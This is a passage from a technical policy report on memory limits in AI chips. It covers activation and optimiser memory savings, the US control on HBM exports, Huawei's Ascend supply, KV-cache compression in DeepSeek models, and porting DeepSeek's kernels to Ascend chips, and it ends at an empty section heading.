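Nvidia's guide ranks the ways to save activation memory by their overhead. The one with the least overhead, which Nvidia calls Memory-Efficient Permutation, changes the order of operations. The model multiplies each expert's output by a routing weight, and the software normally has to keep that output to calculate the weight's gradient. Multiplying by the weight before the expert's last matrix gives the same answer, and the software no longer needs to keep the 7,168 output numbers. In the V3 example, this reduces 78 gigabytes to about 51 with essentially no overhead.

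Lower precision comes next. Storing activations in FP8 halves their size, and the FP4 storage described earlier nearly halves it again.

Recomputation saves more memory but takes more time. In its most thorough form, the chips keep only the input to each layer and run the layer again during the backward pass. For the same 4,096 tokens, V3's layer inputs take up 3.6 gigabytes, plus working space for the layer in progress. But the extra forward pass raises the arithmetic from six operations per weight and token to eight, an increase of a third. Recomputing a whole expert layer may also require sending the tokens to their experts again.

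Most developers therefore recompute selectively. Normalisation is a good candidate because it produces large outputs from little arithmetic. DeepSeek recomputed normalisation and some of the attention projections in V3, and the Aurora team's library lets users choose between normalisation, attention and expert layers. Zhejiang Lab gained speed from FP4 storage because it freed enough memory for the lab to recompute less.

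### Smaller optimiser state

The optimiser's averages take up the most memory in the usual training method, and DeepSeek halved that memory by storing them in BF16. For V3 this saved 2.7 terabytes, equal to the entire memory of 34 H800s, and DeepSeek reported no visible loss of quality.

The saving depends on how fast the averages change. With V3's settings, each step replaces 5 per cent of the average of squared gradients with the newest value. BF16 can register changes of that size, since its rounding error is at most about 0.4 per cent. With another common setting, each step replaces only 0.1 per cent, so rounding would erase many updates and the average could stop changing.

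Other optimisers need even less memory. Some store both averages in 8 bits, with a scale for each block. Muon, which several Chinese labs use, keeps one average instead of two for most weights.

### Moving data to CPU memory

A server's CPUs have their own memory, which is much cheaper per gigabyte than HBM and which the HBM control does not cover. The drawback is that the GPU's connection to this memory is slow. An H100 reads its HBM at 3,350 gigabytes per second but exchanges data with the CPU at only about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction.

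A transfer rate of 64 gigabytes per second is plenty for the optimiser state in a large run. The CPU can keep the averages and the precise weights, receive the gradients once per step, and return the new weights. Spread over V3's 2,048 GPUs, the gradients come to 1.3 gigabytes per GPU, which takes about 0.02 seconds to send, compared with 19.9 seconds for a full step. Activations are harder to move, because every micro-batch produces many gigabytes of them.

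On a single server, the weights themselves may have to move between GPU and CPU memory, and transfers take up much more of the time. *OOM* (2026) presents a system for this case that decides which data to keep on the GPU and which to move. It averaged 1.58 times the speed of PyTorch's FSDP2 on an H100 and 4.08 times on an RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. It also used the least CPU memory of the systems compared. However, FSDP2 was also moving data to the CPU in these tests, so the figures do not compare offloaded training with training entirely in HBM.

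*OOM* concludes that training all the weights of a mixture-of-experts model on one server is now practical. This helps small teams adapt existing models, but it does not provide the computing power needed for pretraining. Eight GPUs running at the speed of DeepSeek's H800s would need about 40 years to repeat V3's final training run, however much memory they had.

### The December 2024 control on HBM

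The US wrote its HBM control to slow the production of AI chips in China, which relied on imported memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) requires a licence to send HBM to China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a measure called memory bandwidth density:

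memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ area of the stack or package (mm²)

The control applies to memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Each of the five memory stacks in an H100 supplies 670 gigabytes per second from roughly 120 square millimetres, a density of about 5.6. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), every stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in production at the time exceeded the threshold. BIS chose density over bandwidth alone so that chipmakers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. LPDDR, the memory in phones and laptops, falls far below the threshold because a typical package supplies about 70 gigabytes per second from a larger area than an HBM stack.

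The control has an exception for the slowest HBM. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce strengthens export controls on advanced computing* (2024), companies from the US and certain allied countries may, under conditions, ship stacks with a density below 3.3 directly to a packaging site. BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence for other sales to Chinese-headquartered firms.

The control mainly restricts South Korean companies, because it extends to foreign-made memory that depends on American technology. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron earn nearly all of the world's HBM revenue. A separate part of the rule expands the definition of advanced memory to include HBM. This matters because China's memory makers need foreign equipment, and the US restricts equipment for factories that make advanced chips.

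The control does not cover HBM in the same package as a processor if the package's main function is processing. BIS applies its processor limits to those packages instead, so Nvidia could sell the H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that the exclusion has also created a smuggling route. One smuggler's firm designs processors too weak to need a licence, and packaging companies outside mainland China attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where technicians melt the solder and remove the memory, often cracking or warping it. A broker in Shenzhen said the price of a unit of HBM3E, a recent generation, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. The account relies on anonymous sources and gives no volumes.

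### Huawei's memory supply

Chinese buyers had time to prepare for the control. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis estimate that China had procured 13 million HBM stacks. Samsung sent 7 million of them in the month between the control's announcement and the date exporters had to comply. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million chips.

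The research group Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Its median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips this year:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

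Only 16 per cent of these chips use Chinese HBM. Together, the chips have the peak arithmetic performance of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Epoch calls its estimate of smuggled HBM highly speculative, but the true amount would have to be many times larger to change the comparison much.

The Chinese share should grow. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) says CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory chips, plans to begin limited production of HBM3E by the end of the year. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips meet the specification, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, and one source put their performance closer to that of the previous generation. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But by then Nvidia will get far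 more arithmetic from each gigabyte, so chips built with Chinese HBM would still supply about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

Nobody outside Huawei's supply chain seems to know exactly what memory is in the 950PR. Huawei calls it HiBL 1.0 and describes it as its own kind of HBM, but has not named the manufacturer, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). Epoch thinks it is closer to LPDDR, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM. Two SemiAnalysis analysts treat it as HBM in their tests of the chip. No Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume, according to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026), and this favours Epoch's view.

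### Pairing weak memory with weak processors

*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) identifies many versions of the 950PR and 950DT that differ in core count, cache size and memory stack height. Chipmakers routinely sort imperfect processors into slower products, a practice called binning. Nvidia bins only the processors, while Huawei also bins the memory and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors.

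This lets Huawei sell parts it would otherwise throw away, which matters when so little of the memory meets the specification. It also makes a slow memory stack less wasteful, because a processor with fewer working cores needs less data. Shan and Patel caution that some of the versions may be simulated or exist only for testing.

Binning makes more work for programmers. A kernel tuned for one version of a chip may run poorly on another with fewer cores or a smaller cache. Chips that train a model together also have to wait for the slowest one at each step, so a lab would need to keep similar chips together or give the weaker ones less work.

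### Whether memory-saving code defeats the control

Memory-saving code works around a shortage of HBM quite well for chips that labs already own. A lab with 256 H800s can train a model of V3's size, which would not fit in the chips' memory without splitting and recomputation. The control cannot affect the HBM in those chips because it is already in China. Licensed chips bring in more HBM. The US is thought to allow each approved buyer 100,000 H200s. If two buyers each took that many, they would receive 28 million gigabytes of HBM, compared with Epoch's estimate of 23 million gigabytes of Chinese HBM in Huawei's 2026 chips.

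Huawei's output is harder to raise with code. The company offers the 950DT with 96 or 144 gigabytes of memory, both at 4 terabytes per second, and Epoch assumes that this year's chips have 96. The HBM for 240,000 of the 96-gigabyte chips would be enough for only 160,000 of the 144-gigabyte ones. If customers accept 96 gigabytes only because of memory-saving code, the code adds 80,000 chips. Each is equivalent to about half an H100, so together they are equivalent to about 40,000 H100s, or 0.2 per cent of Nvidia's output.

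A larger gain would have to come from chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR. Epoch estimates that the 950PR already provides over 40 per cent of Huawei's arithmetic output. How useful these chips are depends on the work. The table shows how many operations each chip can do in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. The figures are for 8-bit arithmetic, except for the 910C.

| Chip | Arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte |
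|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 590 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 1.6 | 625 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 4.0 | 250 |
| Ascend 910C (16-bit) | 752 | 3.2 | 235 |

On paper, the 950PR has about half the arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth of an H100, and more memory. Because both speeds are lower by about the same factor, its slower memory should not be a particular handicap in pretraining. An expert does two operations per weight for each token, so with FP8 weights a 950PR needs about 313 tokens per expert to keep its arithmetic units busy. With 4,096 tokens on each of 64 chips, V3's experts would receive an average of 8,192 tokens each.

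When a model generates text, memory speed limits how much of a chip's arithmetic capacity it can use. Zhao and colleagues describe an inference system in which each chip holds one expert and processes about 32 tokens at a time. That allows only 64 operations for each byte of weights, so a 950PR could use about 10 per cent of its peak arithmetic rate and a 950DT about 26 per cent. This is why Patel and colleagues consider slower memory unsuitable for large-scale inference and for modern reinforcement learning, which generates large amounts of text. Splitting, recomputation and offloading do not help, because a chip must still read the same number of bytes for each new token. Shorter number formats and a smaller KV cache (the stored attention data for earlier tokens) reduce that number.

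Prices suggest that such software has not yet made fast memory unnecessary. The 950DT and 950PR share the same processor design, but TrendForce, citing Reuters, puts the 950DT at over 250,000 yuan and the 950PR at just over 80,000. Buyers would pay about three times as much for the 950DT, mainly to get 2.5 times the bandwidth. DeepSeek, which has some of the best efficiency software of any lab, reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT chips, mostly for inference.

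If software did make slower memory good enough for everything, Huawei's next limit would be the supply of processors. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Chinese factories could make enough processors for over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were no obstacle. Those chips would be equivalent to about 3.8 million H100s, more than four times Epoch's estimate of Huawei's actual output but only a sixth of Nvidia's. Nvidia would gain too, as Epoch points out, because it also faces a shortage of HBM and is considering putting less memory in a future chip.

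## Generating long texts on chips with limited memory

Generating text is also part of training, and it takes up much of the time in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, a stage called sampling or rollout. A program or another model then scores the answers, and a training step makes the better ones more likely. According to *SortedRL* (2026), rollout can take up 70 per cent of the computing resources when answers run to 16,000 tokens. *Seer* (2025) reports that it took 63 to 87 per cent of training time in three production workloads.

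Generation takes up a smaller share of each training step for agents, which alternate between writing and using tools. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion weights to fix software. Generation took 54 per cent of each step, the weight update 23 per cent and starting the test environments 15 per cent.

Memory speed usually limits how fast a chip generates text. When generating a single text with 16-bit weights, a chip does only one operation per byte it reads, far below the 295 an H100 could do. Generating many texts together helps because the chip then reads the weights once for all of them. But it cannot share attention data between texts.

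### The size of an ordinary cache

Attention works in parallel units called heads. A head turns the new token into a query, compares it with a key for every earlier token, and adds up the earlier tokens' values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. Chips store the keys and values in the KV cache so that they don't have to recalculate them for each new token. The cache takes up

2 × L × H × d × s × w bytes,

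where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads in each, d the length of a key or value, s the number of tokens and w the bytes per number. The 2 covers keys and values.

In *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, Singh (2026) applies this to Meta's Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers. In BF16, each token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes. One million tokens would take 328 gigabytes, more than four H100s can hold, and the chips would have to read all of it for every new token. The model already saves memory by using grouped-query attention, in which eight query heads share each key-value head.

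Reinforcement learning runs into this limit. In one *Seer* workload, which used a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, the chips ran short of cache space early in the sampling stage and often had to interrupt answers.

### Latent attention and sparse selection

DeepSeek introduced latent attention in its V2 model and kept it in V3. Each layer compresses a token into 512 numbers, from which every head can derive its own key and value, and stores another 64 numbers that encode the token's position. The total is 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 2,048 in Llama-3-70B. V3 has 61 layers, so in BF16 each token takes 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes. A million tokens would take 70 gigabytes, though V3 doesn't accept texts that long.

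Latent attention also changes the balance between arithmetic and memory. All 128 of V3's heads work on the same stored numbers. Each head uses 576 of them to compare and 512 to collect information, at two operations each, so for every stored token a layer does

128 × 2 × (576 + 512) = 278,528 operations

on 1,152 bytes. That is 242 operations per byte, compared with 8 for Llama-3-70B.

V3.2 added sparse selection. A small component called the indexer quickly scores every earlier token, and the main attention reads only the highest-scoring ones. The chips still have to store the data for every earlier token, because a token skipped at one step may be selected at a later one. Singh points out that such methods therefore reduce the memory bandwidth needed but not the memory capacity.

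### V4's compressed attention

V4 also stores fewer entries. Its layers alternate between two types of attention:

- Compressed sparse attention merges every 4 tokens into one entry, using learned weights. An indexer then selects the entries to read, up to 1,024 in V4-Pro.
- Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries.

Every layer also keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since nearby words tend to matter most. Each entry has 512 numbers that serve as both key and value. The 64 that encode position are stored in BF16 and the other 448 in FP8, so an entry takes 576 bytes instead of the 1,024 it would take all in BF16.

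*DeepSeek-V4* reports that at one million tokens the cache is about 2 per cent of the size of a common baseline, grouped-query attention with 8 heads of 128 numbers in BF16. The published settings allow a check. V4-Pro has about 30 layers of the first type, which also store a 64-byte indexer key with each entry, and 31 of the second:

30 × (576 + 64)/4 + 31 × 576/128 ≈ 4,940 bytes per token

The baseline with 61 layers takes 249,856 bytes, which confirms the ratio of 2 per cent. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro's cache is 10 per cent the size of V3.2's, which was already compact.

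The saving in memory traffic is even larger. Under the same settings, at a length of one million tokens, V4-Pro reads about 0.64 gigabytes of cache for each new token, mostly indexer keys, while the baseline reads all 250 gigabytes of its cache. The baseline would read as much as V4-Pro does at a length of only about 2,500 tokens.

### V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek's newer and smaller model, V4.1-Flash, shares caches between layers. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model has 40 layers, but only four create a cache for the whole text. Three merge every two tokens into one entry and the fourth keeps an entry for every token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. The other layers reuse these entries, except the first two, which use only the latest 128 tokens.

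The model also stores the entries in FP4. With one 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, an entry takes 256 + 32 = 288 bytes. The indexer key adds 68 bytes, so the cache takes 2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token, the figure DeepSeek reports.

| Model | Cache per token (bytes) | Cache for 1 million tokens (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 327,680 | 328 |
| DeepSeek-V3, in BF16 | 70,272 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 4,940 | 4.9 |
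| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3,500 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 | 0.9 |

Like the FP4 storage on Hopper chips, this cache works without FP4 arithmetic units, and DeepSeek chose the format partly for that reason. DeepSeek reports a marginal loss of quality from FP4 storage. V4.1-Flash performs better than V4-Flash overall, but it has nearly twice as many weights and trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the smaller cache.

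DeepSeek relies on saved caches in reinforcement learning. Once enough answers are finished, the system pauses the rest, updates the weights on the same chips, then resumes the unfinished answers from their saved caches. Raising the maximum length to one million tokens during this training kept improving the model's results on very long tasks.

### Why the H20 suited generation

The H20 is far slower than the H800 at arithmetic, but it has 19 per cent more memory bandwidth and 20 per cent more memory. Two groups have compared the chips in reinforcement learning. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that, per dollar of rent, the H20 was 2.72 times as good as the H800 at generating answers, while the H800 was 3.12 times as good at training. Gao and colleagues compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same. Export controls limit chips, not budgets, so the table converts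 both results to speed per chip.

| Work | Speed of one H20 relative to one H800 |
|---|---|
| Generating answers to mathematics problems (Yan and colleagues) | 95% |
| Training on those answers (Yan and colleagues) | 11% |
| Rollout with few turns and long answers (Gao and colleagues) | 42–68% |
| Rollout with many turns, in a game (Gao and colleagues) | as low as 18% |

The last result is poor because the model has to process new input at every turn. It can process many input tokens at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte read from memory. The H20 is therefore good at generating long answers but not at every kind of sampling.

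A lab with both types of chip can divide the work between them. On the same budget, Yan and colleagues trained 1.31 to 1.50 times as fast with a mixture as with one type of chip. The two types can be in separate data centres. *StreamRL* (2025) describes a test with H20s in one and H800s in another, which raised throughput per unit of hardware cost by 23 to 31 per cent. The sites had to exchange large amounts of data only when the weights changed.

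The case for banning the H20 rested on its strength in generation. In April 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) told the Commerce Department that the chip's memory made it critical for reinforcement learning and for generating synthetic training data. The licence requirement that halted H20 exports that month also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to a company statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*. When the administration reversed course in July, 20 policy specialists argued in a second ARI letter that the H20 outperformed even the H100 at inference.

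Somala's *Ban the H20* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia made over a million H20s in 2024, most of them probably for China. A million H20s have the arithmetic speed of 150,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of 1.2 million H100s.

How much of that bandwidth a lab can use depends on the model. At 16 bits, an H20 can do only 37 operations in the time it takes to read a byte from memory. Llama-3-70B's attention needs 8 operations per byte, so memory speed is the limit and the H20 is slightly faster than an H800. V3's attention needs 242, so the H20 is limited by its computing speed and, at peak rates, would take about 5.5 times as long as an H800.

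Somala recognises that latent attention makes arithmetic more important for short and medium texts, but argues that memory still limits very long ones. This is true of attention itself on an H100, which can do 295 operations per byte read from memory while latent attention needs only 242. On an H20, arithmetic is the limit for attention at any length. DeepSeek's method of shrinking the cache therefore weakened the argument that the H20 was better than an H100 for inference, at least for DeepSeek's models. Sparse selection has since reduced the arithmetic as well. At one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the operations per token that V3.2 does.

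The H20 also has more competition now. In July 2025 the chair of the House Select Committee on China wrote that the H20 significantly outperformed any chip Chinese firms were mass-producing. Huawei's 950DT matches the H20's memory bandwidth and has more than three times its 8-bit arithmetic speed, though the shortage of HBM limits how many Huawei can make.

### Longer texts or more texts per chip

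A smaller cache lets a lab use its limited HBM for longer texts, or for more texts at a time. Suppose a lab runs V4-Pro on 16 H20s, which together have 1,536 gigabytes of memory. The weights take up about 850 gigabytes, leaving 686 for caches, ignoring working space. That is enough for two texts of a million tokens with the baseline cache, or nearly 140 with V4's. For texts of 100,000 tokens, the numbers are 27 and nearly 1,400.

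Larger batches also make better use of the arithmetic units. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit arithmetic, an H20 needs about 20 tokens per expert to keep them busy. V4-Pro sends each token to 6 of its 384 experts, so an expert receives 20 tokens when the chips generate about 1,280 texts at once. The 16 H20s can hold that many texts of 100,000 tokens each with V4's cache, but with the baseline cache the lab would need over 300 more H20s just to store them.

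Once arithmetic becomes the limit, generating more texts at once no longer raises an H20's output. An H800 reaches that limit only at about eight times as many texts. Cache compression therefore lets chips with limited memory generate more text, but it also gives chips with fast arithmetic a larger advantage.

It could also make slow memory more useful. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) recommends generating long texts on chips with fast memory and large batches of short texts on cheaper chips with slower memory. If a million-token text causes no more cache traffic than a short one used to, a chip such as Huawei's 950PR could generate more of the long texts. This is an inference from the sizes, not a measured result.

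Compressing the cache doesn't reduce the memory that the weights take up. For short texts, the weights account for most of the memory traffic, and Singh calculates that compression has a negligible effect on speed. DeepSeek has also used some of the memory saved to make its models bigger. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights in its main network, compared with V4-Flash's 284 billion, plus 196 billion in lookup tables. The tables can be stored in ordinary server memory when the model serves users, but DeepSeek keeps them in GPU memory during reinforcement learning. In FP8 they take up about 196 gigabytes, as much as the caches of 220 texts of a million tokens each.

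A smaller cache also does not reduce the memory needed for gradients and optimiser state in the training step that follows sampling. A lab that generates its answers on H20s still needs other chips, or a great many H20s, to train a model on those answers.

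## Moving kernels from Nvidia to Huawei and AMD chips

DeepSeek wrote DeepGEMM, DeepEP and most of its other efficiency software for Nvidia GPUs first. To get the same gains on a Huawei or AMD chip, someone has to port the kernels, which means rewriting or recompiling them to run well on that chip.

A compiler turns a CUDA kernel into instructions that only Nvidia chips can execute. The source code of the fastest kernels also depends on Nvidia hardware. DeepGEMM, for example, controls Hopper's tensor cores with WGMMA instructions, which other chips lack. A developer can replace such instructions one by one and still get a slow program, because the original programmer tuned the whole kernel to one chip.

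### How the chips differ

| | Nvidia Hopper | AMD MI250 and MI300 series | Huawei Ascend 910 and 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | tensor cores | matrix cores | cube cores |
| Other arithmetic | CUDA cores in the same processor | vector units in the same processor | separate vector cores, two for each cube core |
| Threads that run in step | 32 | 64 | no such groups on the 910; the 950 adds a threaded mode |
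| Fast memory that the programmer controls | 228 KB per processor | 64 KB per processor | separate buffers for matrix inputs, sums and vector data |
| Floating-point formats under 16 bits | FP8 | none on the MI250, FP8 on the MI300 series | none on the 910, FP8 and FP4 on the 950 |

The largest difference is Huawei's split between cube and vector cores. On Hopper, DeepGEMM multiplies on the tensor cores and scales the sums on the CUDA cores without the data leaving the processor. On Huawei's Ascend chips, the cube and vector cores run separate programs, and on the 910 they can exchange data only through global memory, which all the cores share.

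He, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *W4A16 Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication on Decoupled Architecture*, measured how much performance this loses. Their kernel stores weights in 4 bits and multiplies in 16. Cube cores cannot convert between formats, so the vector cores unpack the weights and write them to global memory, and the cube cores read them back. The stored weights are a quarter of the usual size, so when memory traffic is the limit, the kernel could in theory run about four times as fast as ordinary 16-bit multiplication, but it ran at most 1.48 times as fast. For each weight, the kernel reads 0.5 bytes, writes 2 and reads 2 back, for a total of 4.5 bytes of traffic, compared with 2 in the ordinary kernel. That it ran faster despite this suggests that the chip's cache absorbed much of the extra traffic.

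Ascend chips also have parts that make some work easier. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that the Ascend 950 has a separate engine that moves data between chips and adds up results on the way. The H800's own processors have to do this work. The 950 also has small Arm processors that plan irregular tasks, such as dividing texts of different lengths among the cores, without waiting for the server's CPU.

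Shan and Patel tested a 950PR with 28 cube cores and 56 vector cores. Their program measures memory delay by following a chain of addresses in which each read gives the location of the next. With up to 18 copies running at once, the delay was about 134 nanoseconds. It rose to 182 with 56 copies and to 391 with 64, because eight copies had to wait for a second round. A kernel that divides its work into 64 equal parts could take about twice as long on this chip as one that uses 56.

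The tests also showed that the cores form two groups with different patterns of delay across the same addresses. The groups match the chip's two dies. Software addresses the memory as a single pool, but some of it is closer to one die than to the other.

### From TileLang to an Ascend program

TileLang is an open language for writing kernels. A team at Peking University started it, and DeepSeek adopted it for production. It looks like Python, and its compiler builds on Apache TVM, an older open compiler for AI programs. A matrix multiplication takes just over 30 lines in TileLang and usually more than 500 in CUDA, according to *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网.

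For Huawei's chips, TileLang relies on CANN, a software layer that includes Ascend C (Huawei's language for kernels), compilers, ready-made kernels, a communication library called HCCL, and the runtime that loads programs onto the chip. Huawei began publishing CANN's source code in August 2025 to attract developers.

Suppose a programmer wants to multiply two matrices, A and B, of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers each:

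1. The programmer divides the result into tiles, for example 1,024 tiles of 128 by 128. For each tile, the TileLang code copies a piece of A and a piece of B into on-chip memory, multiplies them, adds the product to a running total and moves on to the next pieces. One line requests a three-stage pipeline, so that the next pieces load while the chip multiplies the current ones.
2. The compiler replaces general commands with the target chip's own. "Multiply these two pieces" becomes a WGMMA instruction for Hopper, an MFMA instruction for AMD or a matrix operation in Ascend C for Huawei.
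3. The compiler reads the chip's specifications, which it keeps in a standard form for all targets.
4. It then rearranges the program to suit the chip. On an Ascend, the pieces of A and B have to go into the cube core's input buffers and the running total into another buffer, while any scaling or conversion goes to the vector cores.
5. It writes two programs, one for the server's CPU, which launches the work, and one in Ascend C for the chip.
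6. CANN compiles the Ascend C program into machine code, and its runtime starts it on the chip.

The 950PR that Shan and Patel tested has 28 cube cores. If each core handles one tile at a time, the chip needs 37 rounds to process the 1,024 tiles, with 16 cores busy in the last round. An H800, which has 132 processors, needs eight rounds.

The steps that depend on the chip are separate from the rest of the compiler, so supporting a new chip means adding one module. 雷峰网 lists AMD chips, Apple chips and the Ascend 950 as officially supported, though the features for Nvidia chips are the most complete. An Ascend edition of TileLang can also compile through an intermediate code called AscendNPU IR instead of Ascend C.

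At best, only simple kernels can run on every chip from one set of code, despite the broader claim in the article's subtitle. A tile size that suits Hopper may not fit an Ascend buffer, and a kernel that passes data back and forth between matrix and vector units needs a different design on a chip that separates those units. DeepSeek describes its Ascend kernels as counterparts to the Nvidia ones.

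### The release of 30 September 2026

When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, only Nvidia's software could run it well on the first day. Huawei's developers moved quickly to support V3.2-Exp in September 2025, Tom's Hardware reported. When V4 was released in April 2026, Shan and colleagues found that Huawei's software also worked from the first day, while AMD's did not work properly. This support was for inference, and Chow and Chen noted in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training.

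On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek published Ascend versions of six of its tools:

| Tool | What it does | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| TileLang | compiles kernels | training and inference |
| DeepGEMM | multiplies matrices | training and inference |
| DeepEP | moves data between chips | training and inference |
| TileKernels | handles routine vector arithmetic and memory operations | training and inference |
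| FlashMLA | computes sparse attention | mainly inference |
| DeepSelect | picks out the data that later steps need | training and inference |

FlashMLA also includes a backward pass, but only for ordinary dense attention, not for the compressed and sparse kinds in V4.

The announcement did not mention licences. TileLang and FlashMLA use the permissive MIT licence, and DeepSeek put the Ascend code for both in their existing repositories. DeepGEMM and DeepEP have separate repositories for Ascend.

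DeepSeek said the tools came close to the hardware's limits in several key tests, according to 龙 in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek×昇腾950适配再提升* (2026) gives detailed figures for FlashMLA. The table shows its speed on the Ascend 950 in trillions of operations per second, with the share of the hardware limit in brackets.

| Task | At release | After the November update |
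|---|---|---|
| Processing input | 410 (95%) | 425 (98.5%) |
| Generating text | 360 (83%) | 372 (86.1%) |

These figures imply a limit of about 432 trillion operations per second, or 44 per cent of the H800's 16-bit peak. An excellent port can use nearly all of the chip's capacity, but the chip is still much slower than an H800 at this work.

Generating text is further from the limit because the chip keeps the KV cache in FP8 or FP4 and has to convert it to BF16 before the cube cores can use it. 东方财富网 suggests that this conversion is often too slow. He and colleagues found a related problem on the older 910, where the main delay came from moving the converted data rather than converting it. In November DeepSeek also added a kernel that combines attention with the small operations before and after it, which reduces memory access.

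DeepSeek says every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version. Most, but not all, of the kernels in V4's training are written in TileLang. According to 雷峰网, a lab must also replace every call to Nvidia's matrix library, cuBLAS, and its communication library, NCCL, with an Ascend equivalent. NCCL and its Ascend counterpart, HCCL, differ in their commands, their performance and how they handle failures, and a mistake in one data exchange can spoil a training run without producing an error message.

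DeepSeek has published many of the parts for training on Ascend chips, but not a complete training system. DeepSeek and Huawei are developing a system of 128 linked Ascend 950s. According to 雷峰网, DeepSeek still trains mainly on Nvidia chips.

### DeepInfer

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run V4.1-Flash for its customers. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) says DeepInfer has an Apache 2.0 licence and covers kernels, communication, memory management and scheduling. It works on the Ascend 950 and on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A lab with Hopper chips would have to adapt it.

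*Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the open version provides offline inference. This version processes batches of prompts instead of answering live requests. Reinforcement learning needs the same kind of generation, so the code could also help with the sampling stage of training, but it cannot update a model's weights.

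DeepSeek published figures from two hours of operation on Ascend 950DT chips. The average request had about 98,000 input tokens. The median wait for the first output token was 277 milliseconds, and output then arrived at about 138 tokens per second per request.

The wait is short because most of the input tokens were already cached from earlier requests. *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, an analysis by a contributor to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, puts the 950DT's speed at about 30,000 input tokens per second. At that rate, one chip would need more than three seconds to process 98,000 new tokens, and eight chips doing nothing else would need 0.4 seconds. A lab that processes mostly new text should therefore expect much longer waits than DeepSeek's 277 milliseconds.

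The contributor took these speeds from DeepSeek's charts, which compare the 950DT with Nvidia's B200 in the same setup. In processing input, the 950DT was about 37 per cent as fast as the B200. In generating text, the gap depended on the load:

| Texts per chip | 950DT (tokens per second) | B200 (tokens per second) | 950DT as a share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
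| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

The 950DT is rated at 18 per cent of the B200's 8-bit arithmetic speed and half its memory bandwidth. With only eight texts per chip, neither chip is near its limits, so good scheduling matters more than the hardware. As the load grows, the B200 has more spare capacity to use. DeepSeek has not published how many texts each chip handles in production. With 64 texts, the 950DT generates about 130 tokens per second for each text, close to the 138 that DeepSeek reported, so the contributor estimates a load of around 64. At that load, the 950DT would do nearly half the work of a B200.

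The open code may be slightly slower than DeepSeek's own. 钛媒体 notes that it lacks one hand-tuned part of the attention kernel, which makes the whole system up to 5 per cent slower.

### V4-Flash on AMD's MI250

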